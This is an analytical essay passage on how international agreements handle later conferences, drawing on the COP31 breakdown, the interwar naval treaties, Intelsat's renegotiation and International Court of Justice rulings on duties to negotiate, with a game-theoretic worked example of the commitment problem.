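The stocktake's sentence on fossil fuels became the main dispute at the next conferences. In Belém, Colombia led more than 80 countries that wanted the COP to address the phase-out of fossil fuels, and many delegations favoured a roadmap for it. The Arab Group replied that text aimed at any sector of its members' economies was "off the table". The final decision did not mention the subject. It called for efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035, and it launched a "Global Implementation Accelerator" and a "Belém Mission to 1.5". The parties also agreed to create a mechanism to support workers and communities affected by the move to clean energy. Corrêa do Lago announced that Brazil would write two roadmaps on its own authority, one on fossil fuels and one on deforestation.

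A year later the compromise failed. COP31 opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026. Turkey chaired it and Australia led the negotiations. It was due to close on 20 November but ran until the 22nd, longer than any previous COP. The two presidencies proposed an overall political decision, the Antalya Pact. Goodfellow (2026), an advocate of voting reform, reports in *The COP We Need #6* that the final draft mentioned technologies that capture carbon and recalled the Dubai stocktake decision "in its entirety", but did not repeat the words "fossil fuels".

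COP31 ended without an overall agreement, the first COP to do so since Copenhagen in 2009. The European Union, Britain, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize objected to the proposed deal. The conference's president, Murat Kurum, said, "We recognise that there is no consensus on this document" (McFarlane and Hobson, 2026, *COP31 climate talks break down as EU and others reject deal*).

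Accounts differ on who caused the failure. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) reports that a coalition of oil exporters, led by Saudi Arabia and joined by Russia, blocked any language on fossil fuels, while more than 130 parties refused a text without it. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), Chatterjee and Kung blame the European Union for threatening to walk out. They write for Third World Network, which is sympathetic to developing countries, and rely partly on unnamed sources. They report that the claim of 130 supporters was contradicted during the talks, because negotiating groups with more than 100 members between them did not back a fossil fuel roadmap.

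Together these figures come to more than 230 countries, but the convention has only 198 parties. Some governments may have wanted the words "fossil fuels" but not the roadmap, or may have told each side what it wanted to hear. Because the parties did not vote, nobody can tell how many governments wanted what. When consensus fails, each side can claim that it spoke for the majority.

In Antalya, the governments that wanted stronger action used the consensus rule to block a text that many developing countries were prepared to accept. Critics usually say the rule helps oil exporters, who can use it to keep unwelcome words out of any text. The governments that blocked the text probably found it easier to refuse because they had little to lose. The Paris Agreement and its pledges remained in force, and the parties will meet again in Ethiopia in 2027.

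The parties did agree on most of the conference's other work. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports the presidency's count of 36 agreed agenda items, including climate finance and further work on the disputed adaptation indicators from Belém. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) calls some of the adopted outcomes "fairly limited or procedural". Items the parties could not agree on, such as their work programme on cutting emissions and guidance on what pledges should contain, go to the next session automatically under draft rule 16. By default, an unfinished question in a standing conference does not lapse, but the parties can carry it forward for as long as they like.

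How the COP takes decisions was one of the items carried forward. Panama had warned beforehand that it would object to any decision that did not open a path to majority voting. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports that the first draft of the pact proposed high-level consultations on this, with a dialogue in June 2027 and a summary for the next COP, although it still described the process as "consensus based". That plan was lost with the pact. On 3 December the head of the secretariat, Simon Stiell, announced changes to the way his staff support the talks. The changes include more continuity between summits but, as The Straits Times notes in *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026), they do not drop consensus. Only the parties can do that, and under the present rules a few of them can prevent it.

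### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first departure took effect in November 2020, and President Biden reversed it within four months. Donald Trump ordered the second on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. In January 2026 he also announced that the United States would leave the 1992 convention. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) says this exit is due to take effect in 2027. Until then the United States is still a party to the convention, though not to the Paris Agreement, and could have attended the Antalya conference by right.

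The United States sent no delegation to Antalya or Belém. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) counts 197 other nations represented in Antalya, and *UN’s COP31 Climate Conference Fizzles Out as Global Policy Divides Deepen* (Berwyn, 2026) puts the number of participants at more than 100,000. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) describes American lawmakers and governors, able to make speeches but not to negotiate, who packed the venues after the Democrats' midterm victories and promised that their country would return.

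So the departure of the most powerful member did not reduce attendance or prevent either meeting. Its effect on decisions is harder to judge. An absent government cannot object, so the United States gave up its power to block decisions. Without it, the parties reached a general decision in Belém but failed to reach one in Antalya, where oil exporters were in dispute with governments that wanted to name fossil fuels. American diplomats might have brokered a compromise, as they did with China before the Paris conference, but under Trump they would more likely have sided with the exporters. Yaw Bediako Osafo, a Ghanaian who leads a group of African negotiators, told Gelles and Friedman that everyone used to listen when the Americans spoke. His remark is good evidence that the United States lost influence, but it does not show how the United States would have used it.

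The damage to the pledges is clearer. Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, reports that UNEP now expects 2.6°C of warming this century if the remaining countries keep their promises, 0.3°C more than a comparable estimate last year. UNEP names the abandoned American pledge as one of the causes of the increase. A government could have done the same harm by staying in the agreement and ignoring its pledge, because the treaty does not oblige parties to meet their targets.

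Leaving the convention may matter more in the long run than leaving the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement. Biden rejoined Paris in 2021 with a letter and a thirty-day wait, but a future president would first have to rejoin the convention. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval would still authorize that.

### What the meetings can take credit for

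Some results could only have come from the conferences. These include the pledge cycle, a common system of national reporting, the rules for trading emission cuts between countries, and a fund for countries damaged by climate disasters. The parties agreed to create the fund in 2022 and had it operating, at least on paper, a year later. Governments built most of this piece by piece over many sessions, with a permanent staff to keep the drafts and the data, which would have been hard for a conference that met once every 25 years.

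Supporters claim much more. Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, says that without UN climate cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming, compared with about 2.6°C if countries implement their current pledges. Stiell runs the secretariat, and his lower figure assumes that every government keeps its pledges. At the time of the Paris conference, UNEP was already projecting around 3 to 3.5°C, and it now estimates 2.8°C under the policies that governments actually have in place. That is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than Stiell's figures suggest.

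It is also hard to say how much of the improvement the meetings caused. UNEP notes that since 2015 solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Chinese manufacturers and German subsidies did much to lower solar prices, and both might have existed without a COP. But the European Union wrote much of its climate law to meet targets it had accepted under Kyoto and Paris, and many governments announced their target dates for net zero emissions in time for a conference. The conferences probably deserve a share of the credit, but any precise figure would be a guess because nobody can observe a world without them.

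Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by analysts independent of the UN, finds that collective action has essentially stalled for five years. From 2021 to 2024, the group projected 2.6°C of warming under current policies. It now projects 2.7°C. Its estimate for 2030 and 2035 targets stayed at 2.6°C after the latest round of pledges, the first to follow a stocktake. The COP met six times between 2021 and 2026, and governments completed the stocktake as the treaty required. These years give little support to the idea that regular review by itself strengthens pledges, though this is a rough test and governments might have slipped further without the meetings.

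Critics go further and argue that the conferences replace decisions with process. They can point to the agenda, which still carries the adequacy review due in 1998 and the voting proposal of 2011. Each climate fund has its own procedure for accrediting applicants, and one delegate in Belém complained that poor countries could not afford consultants to fill in 200-page forms. When the parties could not agree on fossil fuels, they launched an accelerator and a mission. All this activity can make a refusal to decide look like progress, and a government that wants delay can get it without having to defend it.

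The complaint is fair about emissions, but the problem may be the decision rule rather than the yearly schedule. A standing conference could vote, as many international bodies that meet every year do. A single high-stakes meeting did not serve the climate better either. The parties had set Copenhagen in 2009 as the deadline for a new agreement, and more than a hundred heads of state and government came, but the COP could only "take note" of the accord that a few of them wrote. If the treaty had provided for only one conference, the effort could have ended there. Because the COP met again, the parties could set a new deadline of 2015 at Durban in 2011, and they met it in Paris. They did so partly by dropping the demand for binding emissions targets, which had divided them in Copenhagen.

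## What happens when power shifts before the conference

The Paris Agreement survived the American departures partly because it requires little of its members. A clause that postpones the division of something valuable comes under more strain, because one party may be much stronger when the conference meets than it was at signing, and may no longer have a reason to keep its promise.

Political scientists call this the commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon used it to explain why two governments may fight even when both know of a peaceful settlement that would leave them better off. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of war that look different. Their models are about war, but the same reasoning applies to any agreement that a party can abandon by accepting some loss.

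### A worked example

Suppose A and B have 100 to divide. If they fail to agree, they lose 20 and divide the remaining 80 in proportion to their strength. When they sign their treaty, A's strength is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, so A's fallback is 48 and B's is 32. Neither will accept less. An agreement saves the 20, and if they split it evenly, A gets 58 and B gets 42. A promises that a later conference will give B its 42.

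By the time the conference meets, A's strength has risen to 0.95.

| | At signing | At the conference |
|---|---|---|
| A's strength | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| A's fallback | 48 | 76 |
| B's fallback | 32 | 4 |
| Shares if they split the saved 20 evenly | 58 and 42 | 86 and 14 |

A can now get 76 by walking out, so it has no reason to accept less. That leaves at most 24 for B, and if A bargains hard, B may end up with little more than the 4 it would get by refusing. A will not keep its promise of 42, even if it was sincere when it signed. It probably won't have to walk out, because B can make the same calculation and will give in to the threat.

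B can also do this calculation before signing, when its fallback is 32, more than the 24 it can hope for later. Suppose the two divide 100 every year and the conference takes place after the first year. A can compensate B with at most the whole 100 in year one, 68 more than B's fallback. After that, B gets at most 24 a year, 8 less than its fallback. The extra 68 covers eight years of these losses but not nine. If B expects to deal with A for longer than that, it does better to break off at once, while its strength is still 0.4. In Fearon's version, the declining state goes to war even though it expects no attack, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger.

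Under Powell's general test, bargaining between parties who care enough about the future breaks down when the shift in power from one bargain to the next is worth more than an agreement saves. In the example, A's strength rises by 0.35, and 0.35 of 80 is 28, which is more than the 20 an agreement saves. A rise of 0.05 would be worth only 4. This is an argument for meeting often, since power would shift less between conferences. But frequent meetings would not protect B's share, which A could reduce a little each time.

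### What the numbers assume

The example assumes that both parties know how strong they are and how their strength will change. It also assumes that no court or outside power can make A keep its word, that A loses nothing else by breaking it, and that each party cares only about its own share. The even split is a simplification. A tougher negotiator might take more of the saved 20, but B's trouble would still come from the change in the fallbacks.

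Whether A keeps its promise depends heavily on how much a breakdown would destroy. Suppose that by the time of the conference a breakdown would destroy 40 instead of 20, perhaps because the two economies have become more dependent on each other. With a strength of 0.95, A would get 57 by walking out, one less than the treaty gives it. A will therefore keep its promise, and B can ignore any threat to leave. Drafters who want to protect a weaker party may do more good by making a breakdown more damaging than by choosing a stronger verb for the conference clause.

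As another remedy, Fearon mentions that a rising state may want to give away some of the sources of its future strength, if it can do so reliably, because this removes its rival's reason to fight early. States rarely do this, but the naval powers tried something close to it in 1922.

### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building large battle fleets in a time of strikes and recession. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy to limit the size of their fleets. The treaty, reproduced in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in the official series Foreign Relations of the United States, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy were allowed 175,000 tons each.

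Japanese naval strategists doubted that they could win a war with 60 per cent of the American tonnage. To make the ratio acceptable, the United States and Britain agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, and Japan accepted a similar limit on its own islands. An American fleet would find it much harder to fight near Japan without forward bases. The United States thus gave up a possible source of future strength, much as Fearon suggests a rising state might.

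The Washington treaty contained four duties to hold a conference:

- Under Article XXI, the powers would meet if any one of them believed that a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security. They could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement.
- Under the same article, the United States had to arrange a conference eight years after the treaty entered into force, to consider new technology.
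- Under Article XXII, a power at war could suspend most of its obligations, and the powers would meet when the fighting ended to consider changes to the treaty.
- Under Article XXIII, any power could give two years' notice to end the treaty, from the end of 1936 at the earliest. The notice would end it for all five powers, and they had to meet within a year of receiving it.

The powers met in Geneva in 1927, before the eight years were up, to extend the limits to cruisers and other smaller warships, but failed. They tried again in London in 1930 and succeeded, though only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted the new limits on total tonnage. Article 23 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed there, required that the parties "shall meet in conference in 1935 to frame a new treaty". This was a strong clause because it fixed a year and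 created a duty to replace the old terms. But it also provided that nothing in the 1930 treaty would prejudice the position of any party at the conference.

The reservation probably made it easier for Japan to sign. Many of its admirals hated the cruiser ratio, but the government could tell them that they would be free to demand a better one in five years. The timing also suited Japan, because the conference would meet while it was relatively strong. According to a history of the conferences published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the Americans agreed not to complete the last of their heavy cruisers until 1938. Japan would have 72 per cent of the American strength in these ships in 1935, and less each year after that.

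### The conference of 1935

On 29 December 1934, Washington received Japan's notice to end the 1922 treaty, two days before the deadline for a notice to end it in 1936. In the US State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934), Cordell Hull acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty and said the limits would stay in force for two more years. He hoped the powers would use that time to negotiate.

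The conference opened in London on 9 December 1935, in the year that the London treaty required and 20 days before the Washington treaty's deadline. Japan attended and demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum for the three largest navies. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, explained in his *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that this would have changed the ratio from 5-5-3 to 5-5-5 or 3-3-3. He objected that equal fleets would make Japan superior because the powers had different needs and vulnerabilities. The other powers rejected the demand, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936.

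Japan kept every promise it had made about the conference. It gave proper notice, turned up on time and argued for a new treaty on its own terms, but the limits on total tonnage still ended on 31 December 1936.

The remaining delegations kept negotiating, and in March the United States, Britain and France signed a weaker *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. It limited the size and guns of individual ships and required governments to announce their building plans, but set no limit on the total size of a fleet. Italy did not sign. Davis told the Senate that only Britain and the United States had been willing to continue the old ratios, so Japan was not the only obstacle.

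Article 28 of the 1936 treaty provided for another conference in 1941, unless preliminary talks showed that it "would not be desirable or practicable". Britain was to begin these talks in the last quarter of 1940. By then it had been at war for a year, and no conference met. The drafters had seen what happened under a firm duty to meet, and understandably wrote a softer one. A firmer duty would hardly have helped, since the treaty also let a party at war suspend its obligations.

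### Did a shift in power end the naval system?

The commitment problem explains part of this story. Japan had seized Manchuria, left the League of Nations and come to believe it deserved more, but it was not the rising party in the worked example. It looks more like B, which expects to be weaker later and prefers to break off early. American industry was far stronger than Japan's, and in 1934 Congress had approved more than a hundred new ships. Japan's cruiser ratio was about to fall, and waiting would have made parity harder to obtain.

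Politics in Tokyo probably mattered at least as much. After the 1930 treaty, a gunman shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had fought for it, and the treaty's opponents gradually drove its supporters out of influential posts in the navy. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, by 1935 nobody in Tokyo dared to stand up to the admirals. The worked example treats each state as a single party with constant aims, but in Japan the officers who decided what to do with the conference had never accepted the bargain that led to it.

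All sides also thought they could cope with a breakdown. British and American leaders were confident of winning an arms race, and the end of the treaty would allow the United States to fortify its Pacific islands again. An arms race had frightened these governments in 1922, and during the 1920s they believed that cutting military spending would help their economies. By the mid-1930s, building warships seemed to create jobs, so an arms race looked less wasteful.

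Overconfidence is more likely to prevent agreement when the parties expect a breakdown to destroy little. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and A puts its own strength at 0.65 while B puts its own at 0.5. If a breakdown would destroy 20, A expects 52 from it and B expects 40. These add up to 92, so some division of 100 would still leave both better off. If a breakdown would destroy only 5, they expect 61.75 and 47.5, which add up to more than 109, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. Fearon treats such disagreements about strength as a separate cause of war. In 1935, they may have been as important as any real change in the balance of power.

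The default outcome also helped Japan, which wanted to escape the ratio and could do so by giving notice and waiting.

Yet the same treaties accommodated another large shift in power without a crisis. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation*, argues that they let Britain hand naval supremacy to the United States gracefully, under the guise of conceding parity. The two governments quarrelled bitterly over cruisers in 1927, but by 1936 they were drawing together against Japan and Germany. Britain could accept its decline because the United States was a probable ally, and it had little reason to fear what the Americans would do with their advantage.

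### Intelsat: control now, renegotiation later

The naval powers let their limits expire if they could not agree on new ones. The founders of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, instead kept their interim terms in force until they agreed on replacements. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia accepted interim terms that gave the Americans control, and promised to negotiate definitive ones later. The terms appear in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

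Intelsat members voted in proportion to their quotas, which also set their share of the costs. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the initial American quota as 60.1 per cent. It would shrink as new members joined, but the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17 per cent in total, which Forethought reports guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent. These figures don't quite match, since 83 per cent of 60.1 is just under 50, so the starting quota was probably nearer 61. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company authorised by Congress, held the American votes and also managed the system.

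The allies had some protection. On fourteen kinds of important decision, such as budgets and the choice of satellite, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so it also needed at least one European member. For some urgent decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after sixty days, so that the Europeans could not block them indefinitely.

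Article IX set out how the members would replace these terms:

1. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on definitive arrangements within a year of the global system starting to operate, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest. The report had to represent "all shades of opinion" and consider whether to make the interim terms permanent.
2. The United States had to convene a conference within three months of receiving the report.
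3. Whatever the conference chose, the result had to follow the aims of the 1964 agreement, be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect the members' investments, and give all parties a chance to contribute to general policy.
4. The parties would try to bring the new arrangements into force by 1 January 1970.

The third step was unusual in that the members fixed some principles in advance, which limited what a stronger party could demand at the conference. But the principles were vague. A "chance to contribute" could mean anything from a veto to a seat at an annual meeting. The article also set no voting rule, so the conference had to write its own.

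Under Article XV, the interim agreement would "remain in effect until the entry into force of the definitive arrangements". So the date in step four was only a target, and the United States would keep its majority as long as the members failed to agree.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 1964 | The interim agreement enters into force |
| October 1967 | The United States presents a paper on definitive arrangements |
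| December 1968 | The committee submits its report |
| 24 February 1969 | The first conference opens in Washington |
| 1 January 1970 | The target date passes without an agreement |
| 1970 | A second conference meets, and Japan and Australia propose a compromise |
| May 1971 | A third conference agrees on the text |
| 20 August 1971 | The definitive agreement opens for signature |
| 12 February 1973 | The definitive agreement enters into force |

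The committee and the United States met both binding deadlines. The talks then took 27 months, and ratification took almost two more years. The interim terms lasted eight and a half years, about three years longer than the founders had planned.

The new terms greatly weakened the American position. No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the system. Comsat lost its permanent role as manager, although it kept a contract for six years. The Americans had wanted a single global system but had to accept that groups of countries could set up regional ones.

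### Why Article XV favoured delay

Suppose A again starts with a strength of 0.6 and a share of 58, but is now growing weaker, and the existing shares continue by default if the conference fails. A loses nothing by refusing every proposal, and B can put pressure on A only by leaving the agreement, which would cause a breakdown. B already has 42, so it gains by leaving only if its strength rises above 0.525, because 0.525 of 80 is 42. Until A's strength falls below 0.475, A can keep its full 58 by letting the talks drag on.

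Forethought reports that in 1964 American negotiators wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible, to make the most of the US technological lead. Comsat also had good reason to be patient between 1969 and 1971, because it held a majority of the votes and the management contract.

It is less clear that the United States stalled once the talks had begun. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* includes a position paper from October 1967, more than a year before the committee's report was due. In Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who led the American delegation in the later stages, said that Leonard Marks, its first chairman, had expected to finish in a single conference, and that President Nixon had thought the end of 1969 would be late enough. They may simply have underestimated how long 69 governments would take to agree, and because of Article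 XV this mistake did not hurt the United States.

### Why the United States gave way

If the United States lost nothing by delaying, it could have refused to give up its majority. There are several explanations for why it conceded.

One explanation for the concession is that the Americans expected to become weaker. Forethought says that everyone in 1964 foresaw a decline in their technological lead and a stronger European position later. Washburn recalled that Comsat's managers saw change as inevitable, because membership had grown from 69 to 79 during the talks and more countries kept building ground stations. He was speaking to Comsat's own history project and had reason to be kind to the company, but the growth was real. However, the decline alone can't explain the concession, because the interim agreement guaranteed the United States its majority even if dozens of countries joined. For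 the decline to matter, the other members needed a way to use their new strength.

They could leave on three months' notice, but they would have needed other satellites to use. In 1964 the Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. By 1970 they had plans for a European communications satellite, but no reliable rocket of their own to launch it. The best evidence on this point is the *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, which U. Alexis Johnson sent to Comsat's president in January 1971. Johnson proposed that the United States promise to launch a European regional satellite only if two-thirds of Intelsat's members found that it would do the organisation no significant harm. He saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a vote if the United States opposed it.

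So the allies could not yet leave easily. But Johnson wanted the Europeans to abandon their own rocket programme, and knew they would do so only if they could count on American launches. The prospect of a rival gave them some leverage several years before they could have built one. That leverage fits the American concession on regional systems quite well. Under the final text, if Intelsat's members judged a proposed regional system harmful, their finding was only a recommendation and carried no penalty. It fits the United States' loss of its voting majority less well, since the United States could have offered the Europeans their own satellites and kept its votes.

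The allies also had leverage that did not depend on rockets. The United States could launch satellites alone, but a global telephone network needed ground stations in other countries, and their governments had to build these or allow someone else to. Governments also decided together, with one vote each, which radio frequencies satellites could use.

American diplomatic aims probably did the most to settle the matter. The Kennedy administration had wanted a global system as a victory over the Soviet Union and a way to win friends in the developing world. Keeping a majority against the wishes of most members would have undermined this. By 1971 Washington also wanted European money and technology for its space programme after the Apollo moon landings. Johnson wrote that the President had told the State Department and NASA to do everything possible to obtain them, and he was openly trying to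 reconcile this with a strong Intelsat. Comsat cared mainly about the satellite business, but the government had wider interests and controlled the delegation.

The example can include such interests. In the version where A's strength rises to 0.95 and its fallback to 76, A might also lose 20 in its other dealings with B if it breaks its promise. Walking out would then be worth only 56 to A, so it would do better to accept the promised 58.

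By 1971 the United States also needed its majority less. Forethought argues that the United States had been willing to give up later influence in exchange for early influence, because the early decisions mattered most. It had used its position to choose satellites in high, fixed orbits, which could serve poor countries with cheaper ground stations, and Intelsat had achieved global coverage in 1969. The concession was also limited. The United States still had 40 per cent of the vote, by far the largest share, and the members promised to give private contractors as much of the management work as practicable after Comsat's six years ended.

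### When the stronger party keeps its promise

Intelsat is an easier case than the worked example. The members expected power to move away from the United States, which had promised to give up roughly what its allies would be better able to demand later. A party that expects to decline has a good reason to settle while it can still get favourable terms. In the worked example, by contrast, A is growing stronger and has promised B a share that B will no longer be able to defend.

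A rising party may still keep its word if the shift is small. A has no reason to walk out until its strength passes 0.725, because 0.725 of 80 is 58. The coffee quotas described earlier changed slowly enough for Brazil, whose share was falling, to accept a new division every few years. A treaty can do little to slow a shift in power, but it can bring the parties together before the shift grows too large.

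If the shift is large, the weaker parties need to control something the stronger one cannot easily replace, like the ground stations Intelsat depended on. They also need to act together. The European governments negotiated as a group in 1964 because they expected better terms that way, and a stronger party could otherwise have won their consent one at a time through separate deals.

Wider diplomatic aims can also keep a strong party to its promise, but they are less dependable because they can change. After the Cold War, the United States cared much less about using satellites to win over other countries. Facing growing competition, developed countries stopped supporting Intelsat as a public organisation, and its members privatised it in 2001. Forethought, which offers Intelsat as a possible model for governing AI, accepts that the United States might be less willing to make such a bargain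 if it expected its dominance to grow.

The United States gave way in 1971 partly because it had already obtained what it most wanted from Intelsat. This made it more willing to concede because its power was expected to decline and it still needed its partners. A party that has what it wants and whose power is growing may instead see no reason to return to negotiations. The weaker parties would be wise to hold back something it wants until the conference has made its decision. If A has everything it needs from B before then, B will have only its fallback of 4 to bargain with.

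## What the law requires of a state that has promised to meet

Japan attended the London conference of 1935 and the United States convened the Intelsat conference of 1969, so nobody had to ask a court what either government was obliged to do. If a state stays away, or attends only to refuse every proposal, its partners can hold it only to what it promised. A conference clause can create four duties, each more demanding than the last.

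- To attend: the naval powers agreed in 1930 that they "shall meet in conference in 1935", and a government that stayed at home would have broken its promise. Many clauses are looser. Under the 1992 climate convention, sessions of the COP "shall be held" every year, but no party has to send a delegation, so the United States did not breach this rule by staying away from Belém in 2025 and Antalya in 2026.
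- To negotiate in good faith: in an Interim Accord of 1995, Greece and its northern neighbour agreed "to continue negotiations" over the neighbour's name "with a view to reaching agreement". They had to try, but they were allowed to fail.
- To reach agreement: the parties promise an outcome, for example to "bring to a conclusion" their negotiations. Governments seldom accept this, because none of them can keep the promise alone.
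- To accept what a majority decides: under Article X(2) of the NPT, the decision on extension "shall be taken by a majority of the Parties". It would bind even a party that voted against it.

Any party can frustrate a duty to reach agreement by holding out, and each can blame the others, even though that duty may look like the strongest of these. Where a majority can decide, it can act without the reluctant state, so that state gains little by staying away. The NPT's rule, however, required a majority of all the parties, so an absence had the same effect as a vote against.

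### How the Court has read duties to negotiate

Much of the law on these duties comes from the International Court of Justice in The Hague, which decides disputes between states and advises United Nations bodies. It has fifteen judges, and a state with no judge of its nationality on the court may appoint an additional judge for its case.

In 1967 West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands asked the International Court of Justice which rules governed the division of the North Sea seabed between them. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted the equidistance rule, which gives each state the seabed nearest to its own coast. Because the German coast curves inwards, the two lines would have met fairly close to shore and cut Germany off from the seabed beyond. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), the Court held by 11 votes to 6 that equidistance was not compulsory. The three states had to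 agree on their boundaries, following equitable principles.

The judgment also set the usual test of good faith. Talks are not "meaningful" if one side insists on its own position "without contemplating any modification of it". The three governments also could not treat negotiation as a formality before equidistance applied automatically. If they could, equidistance would have been the default, and Denmark and the Netherlands could have obtained it by refusing to agree on anything else. The governments settled their boundaries by treaty in 1971. The duty to negotiate worked well here, but all three wanted a boundary and none would have got a favourable one by default.

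A duty to negotiate does not usually imply a duty to agree, as the International Court of Justice's *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018) confirms. The judgment mentions one exception, the NPT's article on disarmament, which the Court had identified in 1996 while answering the UN General Assembly's question of whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) records that the judges split seven to seven on the main answer. With the president's casting vote, the Court held that the threat or use of these weapons would generally be unlawful, but that it could not say whether this was so when a state's survival was at stake.

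Although the Assembly had not asked about disarmament, the judges also found unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith on giving up nuclear weapons and must reach an agreement. In Article VI of the NPT, the parties undertake only "to pursue negotiations in good faith", but the Court read this as an obligation to achieve "a precise result".

That reading is open to doubt, since drafters who wanted a duty to conclude could have written one. But a promise to negotiate for ever without disarming would have given little to the states that renounced nuclear weapons in return. The finding has had little practical effect. An advisory opinion is not binding, and the nuclear-weapon states have not opened the negotiations it describes. The duty also fell collectively on the 182 states then party to the NPT, so it is hard to show that any one government has broken it.

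The ordinary duty to negotiate came before the International Court of Justice in *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011), a case Macedonia brought against Greece. Greece objected to the name Macedonia, which is also the name of a Greek region. In the Interim Accord, it promised not to oppose Macedonia's membership of international organisations as long as they called the country "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". In 2008 Greece objected to Macedonia joining NATO because the two had not yet agreed on a permanent name. The Court found, by 15 votes to 1, that Greece had breached the Accord.

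In its defence, Greece claimed that Macedonia had failed to negotiate in good faith. The judges did not vote on this claim separately, but their reasoning shows how hard it is to prove. Sixteen years without a settlement did not establish bad faith, and leaders on both sides had made inflexible public statements. Macedonia had been willing to hold a referendum on one of the UN mediator's proposals, "Republic of Macedonia (Skopje)", but Greece rejected the name. A state can breach the duty to negotiate in good faith by breaking off contact, delaying without good reason or ignoring agreed procedures, but its accuser needs clear and convincing evidence. A government that does not want an agreement can probably avoid providing such evidence by answering letters and studying each proposal at length.

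Bolivia, which lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, asked the International Court of Justice in 2013 to find that Chile had to negotiate an agreement granting Bolivia sovereign access to the Pacific. In *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean (Bolivia v. Chile)* (2018), the Court found by 12 votes to 3 that Chile had never accepted such an obligation.

Bolivia had relied on almost a century of diplomacy, including the minutes of a meeting in 1920, an exchange of notes in 1950, a declaration by the two presidents in 1975 and eleven resolutions of the Organization of American States. Chile had often said that it was willing to talk. But the International Court of Justice explained that an agreement creates a duty to negotiate only if its terms, its subject and the conditions of the talks show that the parties meant to bind themselves legally. In the minutes of 1920,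 Bolivia's own foreign minister had stated that the declarations created no rights or obligations. The judges also refused to treat many non-binding statements as together creating a binding promise. A government that wants a later conference should therefore insist on the words "shall" or "undertakes", even if its partners often say they are willing to talk.

### What a court can do about a breach

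Even a state that wins its case may gain little. In the Macedonian case, the Court declared that Greece had broken the Accord and treated the declaration as sufficient redress. It declined to order Greece not to object again, because it presumes that a state will act in good faith after losing a case. The ruling did not change NATO's decision. Judge Xue, who thought the Court should not have heard the case, warned that both sides might use the judgment to harden their positions. More than a year and a half later, Georgievski wrote in *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 5 December 2011* that the name dispute was still pending. The two governments, both under new leaders, settled it in 2018, and North Macedonia joined NATO in 2020.

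The judges could not have ended the dispute by choosing a name, because the Accord let them rule on its interpretation and implementation but not on the disagreement over the name. They could judge whether the parties were negotiating properly, but the parties had to agree on a name themselves.

Macedonia could at least sue, because the Accord gave the Court jurisdiction. The Court can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, in a treaty or by a general declaration, and the NPT has no clause giving such consent. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons from 1946 to 1958, filed applications against all nine states that it said possessed nuclear weapons, alleging that they had failed to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had made declarations that the Marshall Islands could rely on. None of the other six accepted its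 invitation to consent to jurisdiction for the case.

In the British case, the International Court of Justice (2016) had to decide whether Britain and the Marshall Islands were already in a legal dispute when the Marshall Islands filed its application. The judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided that they were not. Two months before filing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. But Britain had not attended, and the statement did not specify what Britain had done wrong. Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, a law firm's summary, reports that the cases against India and Pakistan failed on the same ground by nine votes to seven. The Court never considered whether any of the three had broken a duty to negotiate.

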